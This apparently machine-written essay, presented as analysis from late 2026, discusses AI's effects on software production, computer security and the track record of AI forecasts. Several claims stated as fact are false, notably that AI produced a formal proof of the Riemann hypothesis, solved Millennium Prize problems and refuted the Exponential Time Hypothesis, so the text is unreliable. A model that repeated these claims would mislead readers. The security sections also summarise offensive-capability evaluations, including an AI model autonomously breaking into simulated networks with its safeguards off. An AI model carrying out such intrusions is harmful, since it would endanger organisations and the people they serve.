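| Measure | Latest figure | By 2028, if absorption is slow | By 2028, if a delayed rise has begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra releases by developers who use agents | 20 percent | Under 50 percent | Over 100 percent |
| Total use of new apps in their first three months | No increase | Still flat | Clearly rising |
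| Companies reporting any effect on profit | 37 percent | Under 45 percent | Over 60 percent |
| In-house share of US software investment | 13.3 percent | About the same | Above 15 percent |

The number of software releases is probably the best early sign because it should respond before profits do and depends less on the economy. But developers might start releasing the same work in smaller pieces, so a rise would be convincing only if people also used more of the software. A real change might not show up in profits or in-house investment. Business software prices would help to detect it, since suppliers should have to charge less if their customers can build their own programs.

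Growth in programming jobs could have slowed because AI has made each programmer more productive, or because companies have cut hiring in expectation of gains that never come. Employment figures are therefore useful only alongside figures for output. If companies released twice as much software with fewer programmers, AI would clearly have changed the field, but if releases stayed flat as employment fell, companies would have cut staff too soon.

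## What AI has changed in computer security so far

AI now finds flaws in software much faster than organisations can repair them. Until this autumn, these discoveries had led to more repair work but no clear rise in attacks. Since September, attacks do seem to have risen.

### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Dealing with a security flaw takes five stages. Somebody finds a mistake in a program, shows that an intruder could exploit it, and reports it privately to the program's maintainers. The maintainers write, test and release a fix. Finally, every organisation that runs the program has to install the new version.

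AI helps most with the first two stages because a computer can check whether a demonstration works. Reporting is slower because a maintainer has to read each report and decide whether it describes a real flaw. AI can draft a fix in minutes, but someone still has to make sure it doesn't break anything else. Installing the fix is often slowest. A hospital, for example, may have to test the new version with its other systems and find a time when staff can do without their records.

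Speeding up some stages can leave people less safe. When maintainers release a fix, they also reveal that older versions have a flaw. Suppose a hospital takes 20 days to install a fix, and attackers used to need 30 days to exploit a flaw once the fix was public, which left the hospital ten days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the hospital is exposed for 19 days, even if AI also helped the maintainers write the fix in an hour.

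### How long a security task AI can complete

Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, applied METR's time-horizon method to offensive security, the work of attackers and the testers companies pay to imitate them. Ten security professionals provided the human comparison. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts about three hours.

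The level of the time horizon is less certain than its doubling time. In June 2025, Sean Peters, who later formed Lyptus, estimated that the best models had a horizon of only six minutes. Going from six minutes to three hours takes almost five doublings, but at either study's recent pace the horizon should have doubled only once or twice in the roughly eight months between the two sets of models. Much of the rise therefore probably comes from changes in method. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) lists limitations of the first study, including that each model had only one attempt at a task.

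The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons on security tasks at an 80 percent success rate. Over a third of the human completion times in its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* come from experts the institute timed, and the rest are estimates.

| Estimate | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | 50% | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
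| AISI, February 2026, on models since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, on models since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, on models since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |

AISI's February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out. But two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than that trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a new, faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of which takes an expert only 12 hours. AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task, because without the limit the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

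### Simulated networks

AISI also tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these tests, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models completed a much harder test in every finished run. The network in that test had stronger security controls, and AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

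GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts to hack a network, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. But a setup error gave the model a head start, its safeguards were off and no security team was watching. Defenders at a real company would have had at least five hours to notice the intrusion. The test is strong evidence of what the model can do on a network, but much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed against a company with competent defenders.

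AI has also made these skills available to more people. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes security puzzles that novices found very difficult in 2025, even with a chatbot and eight hours. People without security expertise can now solve all of them with an AI agent. RAND adds that tests of attacking skills don't measure how much AI helps defenders, so they can't show which side gains more.

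### What Claude Mythos changed

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but restricted access because it considered the model dangerous. It let selected organisations use the model to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Some suspected Anthropic of exaggerating, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a flaw. In April, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally good because they had seen results for an early version of Mythos, or from tests that were too easy for both models.

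Epoch AI found it much harder to say whether Mythos was better at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it, or about 3.6 times that level, in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free model use, so organisations were also searching much more. An organisation that spent ten times as much on searching and found 3.6 times as many flaws would have spent more per flaw than before.

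Older models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners on it, and Mythos found only one more flaw, a minor one. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos to be as capable as elite human researchers. Both reports could be right if earlier tools had already found most of what Mythos could find in curl.

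Mythos also raised fewer false alarms, partly because it could show that a suspected flaw was real. This may matter more than finding extra flaws. If a maintainer needs two hours to check each report and one report in ten is real, each real flaw takes 20 hours of checking. If half the reports are real, it takes four hours.

### Twice as many flaws on record

The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count found 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people using AI to find flaws. VulnCheck credits Anthropic itself with 442 of the flaws, so Anthropic's Project Glasswing can't directly account for much of the increase.

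Part of the growth has nothing to do with AI. Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks these records, notes that more organisations can now add flaws to the public catalogue. But that probably can't explain how quickly the numbers rose within 2026. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Zero Day Clock had counted 57,883 disclosures for the year by the end of August. If its count is comparable with VulnCheck's, people published about 42,000 more in the next two and a half months, or about 17,000 a month.

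VulnCheck finds that attackers still exploit only about 1.4 percent of published flaws. This sounds reassuring, but a steady share of twice as many flaws means that attackers are exploiting about twice as many:

1.4% of 48,150 ≈ 670, and 1.4% of 100,222 ≈ 1,400

The calculation is rough. Zero Day Clock avoids dividing exploited flaws by published ones because the rules for publishing have changed, and attackers may not have exploited the newest flaws yet. Google, which counts exploited flaws much more narrowly, also found an increase. It counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds.

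Google also found that most of the increase came from attackers quickly exploiting flaws that maintainers had already fixed, as in the hospital example, and less came from attackers finding unknown flaws. This helps explain how AI could uncover so many flaws without an equally large wave of surprise attacks. Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that a VulnCheck researcher judged in July that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

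### The repair backlog

Large software companies now fix flaws much faster. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly update in July. But they also write that since April, AI has been finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them.

Released fixes also create work for the organisations that install them. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to repair flaws that Mythos found. In one week in November, Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration all had outages. Hendrix and Faler cite reporting that suggests rushed fixes were partly to blame.

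Waiting can be worse, because attackers can move quickly once a flaw is public. An estimated 100,000 medical providers use OpenEMR, a free program for patient records. In November researchers published more than 100 flaws in it. VulnCheck had set up vulnerable copies as decoys in seven countries. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours of their entry in the public catalogue. Over the next 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses.

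Few clinics can install a fix within a day of hearing about a flaw, and this case shows how little warning they may get. But we can't tell from attacks on decoys how many clinics lost data, and the speed of the attacks alone doesn't prove that the attackers used AI.

### More attacks, but few new methods

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) spent much of the autumn warning of a rise in attacks that had not yet happened. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been releasing fixes at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks by late September. On 3 November the agency's chief, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months, though experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’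 in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements can both be true because, according to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers combined security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally bought access to other models. This made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw.

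Organisations in several sectors have reported such attacks. Martin adds that one of the tools was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October, and that the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

Familiar kinds of attack can do more damage if they become cheaper. Suppose breaking into a dental practice earns a criminal $300 on average. If each attempt takes $1,000 worth of a skilled person's time, nobody will bother. At $50 an attempt, it pays to attack every practice in the country. Cheaper attacks would spread mostly to small organisations, which have the least money for defence.

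Defenders can use AI too, but less freely. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on, so AI will probably help attackers more in the short term. An attacker can accept a tool that fails nine times out of ten, whereas a company can't let its defences shut down payroll by mistake once a month. But the attacks the NCSC has seen are easy to detect, which helps defenders for now.

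### The attack on lattice cryptography

In November, AI found a weakness in the mathematics of encryption. Unlike a flaw in a program, such a weakness affects even programs without mistakes. The finding lets us test the narrow forecast within computer security.

Much of today's encryption relies on problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built one, but organisations have begun to switch to *post-quantum* encryption in case somebody does. The leading replacements use *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given position is easy in two dimensions but extremely hard in several hundred. The main US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use *structured* lattices, which have extra regularities that make encryption more efficient but might also help an attacker.

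On 30 November Anthropic published lattice results that its unreleased Claude models had found, as Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports. The main result is a method by which a quantum computer could attack some structured-lattice problems. For a lattice with *k* components, each of size *n*, the number of steps grows as follows when *k* is fixed:

steps = *n*^O(log *n*)

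Mathematicians call this *quasi-polynomial* growth. It is much slower than exponential growth, but a method with slower growth can still take more steps at the sizes people use. The table shows why, using made-up formulas in which the old attack takes 2ⁿ steps and the new one takes *n* to the power of 20 log₂ *n*.

| Size *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2²⁰⁰⁰ |
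| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
| 16,384 | 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ | 2³⁹²⁰ |

In this example the new attack is far worse at size 256 and far better at size 4,096. Both US standards keep *n* at 256 and add security by increasing *k*.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of experts, concluded that the attack doesn't break either standard. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. Older attacks need much less computation and are already far beyond practical reach. The panel expects the new attack to improve soon, but doesn't know whether improvements will make the standards easier to break. It recommends continuing the switch to post-quantum encryption, because a quantum computer could break the systems it replaces with far less effort.

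Some of the results help defenders. Anthropic reported no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and other results strengthen the theory behind these systems. The panel considers this meaningful evidence that they are secure.

### Whether the trend in bug-finding predicted it

Extending the trend in bug-finding would have predicted more flaws found in more programs, at lower cost, but not a new mathematical attack. The counts of published flaws mostly cover mistakes in particular programs, and AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so neither measure covers a problem that specialists had studied for years. Erdil's objection to extrapolation applies here, since AI had no record of such discoveries to extrapolate from until shortly before this one.

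Another warning came in July, when Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum system for digital signatures, after about 60 hours of work. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimated effort to break a small version fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, about 67 million times fewer. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, and Anthropic said the method didn't extend to lattice cryptography in general. A reader could easily have taken that statement about one method as reassurance about the whole field. Four months later Claude had found a different method that applied more widely.

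Some cryptographers had also worried about structured lattices before AI found anything. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) disputed an argument from June that the risk to ML-KEM wasn't severe. That argument relied partly on the fact that no known attack exploited ML-KEM's kind of structure to do better than general methods. The lack of a known attack turned out to be weak evidence about what AI would find within five months, although the method it found in November is still no better than older ones against ML-KEM itself.

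AI's proofs in pure mathematics were a better guide to new attacks on encryption than its record with software bugs. CIRG mentions a separate set of recent attacks on structured lattices that depend on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how quickly any algorithm can solve certain logic problems.

Supporters of the narrow forecast can correctly reply that cryptography is part of computer security and that a computer can check the proofs. But they would have predicted the field without foreseeing what AI would do there. If they allow for any discovery in security, including new mathematics, they can't also claim that AI's progress will be more of the same.

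### Whether the effects stay within security

AI's effects on security already reach other sectors. A bank has hired contractors, an aviation regulator has had an outage, and clinics have to protect patient records from attacks that can begin within a day. Changes to encryption will affect even more organisations. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and others have joined the US National Security Agency in urging a fast switch to post-quantum systems. Anyone who runs software has to deal with some of this, whether or not they use AI.

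None of this has yet changed medicine or transport. A field counts as changed only if its own staff routinely hand substantial work to AI, and a hospital that spends more on security still treats patients much as before. By this test, the evidence from security supports the narrow forecast more than the broad one, but the costs extend beyond business software and computer security.

More serious attacks could change a sector's output even if its staff don't use AI. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026). If attacks regularly closed hospitals or stopped trains, AI would have a large effect on medicine and transport without doing the work of doctors or drivers.

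The surge could also fade. Many of the flaws AI is finding are years old, and each one that maintainers fix leaves one fewer for attackers. But AI also helps people write code much faster, and AI-written code that developers accept with little checking has more flaws than code they write themselves. Whether software becomes safer by the early 2030s depends on whether people using AI remove flaws faster than they add them, and on whether organisations learn to install fixes in days instead of weeks.

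## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Nobody can score the narrow and broad forecasts until the end of 2032, but the results of some earlier forecasts of the same kinds are already known. Recent forecasts of AI's scores on particular tests were mostly much too low. People who expected AI to do nearly everything soon have been too optimistic, and those who expected little change in the wider economy have so far been right.

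### Two projections for 2030

In a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI fitted S-shaped curves to the best benchmark scores so far and extended them to 2030. It concluded that by then AI would "assist mathematicians formalising proof sketches". Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language that a computer can check, such as Lean. At the time, most formalisation projects had only tried to translate problem statements from degree courses and competitions.

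Fourteen months later, Alpöge and Claude had a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude had helped to find the proof as well as formalise it. AI had therefore far exceeded the forecast, about four years early. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch AI was forecasting help for mathematicians in general, and the experience of one expert at an AI company doesn't show how useful AI is to a typical mathematician. Epoch AI also called its projections a "fairly conservative baseline", so the forecast was too low as an estimate but held as a minimum.

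Epoch AI thought it plausible that AI would prove substantive results by itself before 2030, but it had no benchmark for this to extrapolate from. Its forecast was close for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check. It thought AI might solve FrontierMath as early as 2027, and the best score reached 94 percent in September 2026. Experts who relied on their own judgement did worse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which experts gave even odds that AI would reach 75 percent on FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2030.

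In the *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues projected that by 2030 AI would complete "well-scoped" software tasks that take people several days. They assumed that the length of tasks AI could complete with 80 percent success would keep doubling every seven months, starting from 30 minutes.

By November the best public models had reached a time horizon of 27 hours, or more than three working days, at 50 percent success. At 80 percent, the longest horizon METR had measured by May was 3 hours 6 minutes, for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The projection hasn't yet come true at the success rate Bengio and colleagues used, but progress is ahead of their trend, which didn't reach three hours until about August 2027. If the horizon doubled every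 seven months from the May figure, it would reach 16 hours, or two working days, in September 2027. At METR's latest doubling time, it would do so in January 2027.

Old data caused part of this error. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, also from February, was already that it could complete tasks that take people just over an hour with an 80 percent success rate. That is twice the task length given in the *International AI Safety Report*. The report did warn that many employers would need a higher success rate and that real work is messier than the tests.

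### Todd's scoring of 18 months

In October, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who had expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

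Many of his figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular surveys of a panel he joined in August 2025. He compares his own forecasts and those of other groups with the results, question by question.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
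| METR's 80 percent time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks people do with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd predicted higher scores on both benchmarks than most of the panel did, so the typical forecast missed by even more. His forecast for time horizons, six hours by the end of 2026, was more accurate.

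He gives two main reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't realized that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark is about as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20. He had forecast 32 percent on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 and 97 percent for 2030. A logistic curve through those two points takes three years to rise from 40 to 94 percent, but the best models made that gain in about nine months.

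Todd has a stake in the result. He has argued since March 2025 that there is a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and a finding that nearly everyone underestimated the pace of progress makes his argument look cautious. One reader of *The case for AGI by 2030* had objected that he relied on company leaders whose job is "to overhype". But Todd didn't write the panel's questions, and he reports the forecasts he got most wrong. He also says that his forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

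The choice of questions probably matters more than his motives. Both benchmarks in the table test mathematics or programming, where progress has been fastest. Choosing different questions can lead to the opposite conclusion. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the "loudest" public predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by September came true. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Extreme predictions attract attention, so a list of famous ones will make people look too optimistic about AI.

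Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey on progress during 2025. The respondents overestimated the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. They expected it to reach 88 percent by the end of the year, and it reached 81. They underestimated AI companies' revenue, expecting only about half of what the companies earned. These figures come from Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

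### Revenue and wider effects

The revenue forecast in the table was off by more than the gap between $90 billion and $100 billion, because the year wasn't over. Epoch AI found in 2025 that AI companies' revenue was tripling every year. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept that pace after July, their combined annualised revenue would reach about $160 billion by the end of December.

Even people who expected very fast progress underestimated revenue. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years and the largest AI company has revenue of $38 billion a year by September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure for that month at around $65 billion.

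AI companies' revenue is a poor measure of AI's wider effects, though. A company that spends $10 million on AI and gains nothing adds as much to that revenue as one that spends the same and doubles its output. This is one way AI companies' sales can grow quickly while the share of businesses reporting any effect on profit stays flat.

Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. They deserve only limited credit, because national output seldom changes much in 18 months for any reason. A forecast of no change would also do well in the 18 months before a major upheaval.

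Forecasts of slow change are more convincing when they start from a known delay. Epoch AI said that AI was unlikely to lead to approved drugs by 2030, because drugs approved by then were already in development in 2025. Better models alone won't make that forecast wrong. Forecasts based on something AI supposedly can't do are much less reliable. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. AI solved one of them in September 2026 and another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

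### Forecasts that AI would do almost anything

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made the best-known forecast of this kind. He wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". That deadline passed in 1985, and machines still can't do all the work that people can.

Simon's forecast was harder to meet than any benchmark forecast because it covered all work. AI can reach 94 percent on FrontierMath by being good at mathematics, but to do every kind of work it must also be able to do the tasks it is worst at. Forecasters can therefore underestimate how quickly AI's best skills will improve and still predict too early a date for AI being able to do everything.

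Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. In the scenario, AI automates coding and then surpasses people at everything during 2027. Ten months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 and found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75 percent, but they considered this a worse indicator. At the 65 percent pace, the events that the scenario places in 2027 would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029.

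The forecasters were particularly wrong about how much AI was speeding up AI research. They concluded that their starting estimate for early 2025 was too high, and that AI's contribution at the end of 2025 was only about what they had assumed for the start of the scenario. They also expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent.

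The pace then picked up. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their figure to about 75 percent in July, and Todd gives a range of 70 to 90 percent, citing Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR's estimates for Anthropic are right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. The same forecast looked too high in February and too low in November. That reversal depends on METR's uncertain estimate, but it shows the risk of calling a forecast wrong before its date.

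People also misread the forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues, who later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their median dates were later. If a forecaster gives an event a 15 percent chance of happening in 2027 and a smaller chance in every other year, 2027 is the most likely year, but the event will probably not happen that year.

### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

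In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains that the company meant a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and could do anything a person can do through a computer. It would work by itself for days or weeks, and its developer could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

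Redwood Research turns this description into three tests. Powerful AI should be able to automate nearly all of AI research, nearly all remote scientific research at a typical company or laboratory in most fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Redwood would consider the prediction clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027.

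Anthropic's prediction will very probably prove too early, although the dates it gave haven't fully passed and companies may have better models that outsiders can't test. As of early December 2026, AI meets part of the prediction's description, having proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. But by METR's assessment it still needs people for the most important parts of model training, so it fails the test for AI research. It also seems far from passing the test for white-collar jobs, since OpenAI's agents complete fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers give them without help.

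Redwood Research also worked out intermediate milestones. By September 2026, research engineers would work about five times as fast, and AI would usually succeed at engineering tasks that take a person many months. Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12 times, but in OpenAI's records AI comes nowhere near succeeding at tasks that long. The comparison combines data from two companies and relies on staff's own estimates. If both findings are roughly right, AI can make engineers much faster while still failing at much of what they ask it to do.

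Redwood Research gave the prediction about a 6 percent chance, mainly because it required much faster progress than existing trends. Its scepticism about the date looks justified, but AI's measured abilities rose faster than the trend it used. That trend pointed to AI completing 16-hour tasks 50 percent of the time and three-hour tasks 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, and AI passed both levels early.

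An earlier prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fits Todd's view of company leaders better. He expected AI to write 90 percent of code by September 2025 at the latest. Anthropic reported passing that share for its own code contributions in September 2026, and most other companies are probably well behind. Todd's rule for short promises allows for delays of up to three times the expected wait. Under that rule, the powerful AI Anthropic forecast in March 2025 could arrive as late as early 2031.

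### The panel's dates of 2047 and 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects something similar to arrive much later. In April and May 2026 the institute asked its panel about a commercial AI system that beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system would have to outperform the 90th percentile of 2025's human workers on at least 90 percent of each job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

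The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25 percent chance that it would happen by 2039. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80 percent gives rough overall chances of 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050.

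These dates don't contradict the broad forecast. Even if AI had transformed law, media and engineering, the panel would have to answer that the system didn't exist yet if AI fell short of good professionals in one other occupation. Acemoglu's doubts about judgement and tacit knowledge could also be correct for some jobs while AI still changes most of the others.

The panel has greatly underestimated near-term progress. In the same survey, the median expert expected the longest 80 percent time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR published a result for Mythos Preview that was nearly that long. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a 2025 question about how important AI would be by 2040, the superforecasters' most common answer rose from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

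### How far recent errors can correct a long forecast

If forecasters have recently expected AI progress to come later than it did, it seems natural to shift their later dates earlier, but it is hard to decide by how much. The table compares the dates people expected with what happened.

| Forecast | Made in | Expected date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do any human work (Simon) | 1965 | 1985 | Not yet |
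| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (experts) | 2022 | 2030 | 2025 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem (AI researchers) | 2024 | About 2054 | 2026 |
| AI writes 90 percent of code (Amodei) | 2025 | 2025 | 2026, at Anthropic |
| AI scores 94 percent on FrontierMath (Todd's curve) | 2025 | 2030 | 2026 |

The forecast about the Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, comes from Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. All three forecasts that underestimated the speed of progress are about mathematics, so they can't show how inaccurate forecasts about law or nursing are.

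Even if the size of the error carries over, forecasters could apply it in two ways. On the curve through Todd's forecasts, FrontierMath scores would have taken 56 months from the date of the forecasts to reach 94 percent, but they took 13. Subtracting the 43-month difference from the experts' median of 2050 moves it to 2046. Dividing the whole wait until 2050 by the ratio of 56 to 13 moves it to about 2032. The first method assumes that forecasters missed a one-off jump, while the second assumes that they will keep underestimating the rate of progress. Eighteen months of results is too short a record to show which assumption is right.

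The direction of the errors can also change. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected progress to be too fast. In the following years they expected it to be too slow, so correcting for the earlier error would have made their forecasts worse. Expert surveys have been uneven as well. One commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* thinks the experts of 2016 did fairly well, but complains that those of 2022 predicted it would take five years to reach several milestones that ChatGPT reached within months.

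The recent misses also provide less evidence than the same number of independent errors would. Scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro rose when developers began training reasoning models, as did METR's time horizons, so forecasters who missed that change got all three wrong. Todd says that he had corrected his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. Someone who already uses a four-month doubling time for software tasks has made much of the same correction. Moving the resulting dates even earlier because past forecasters underestimated progress would count the same evidence twice.
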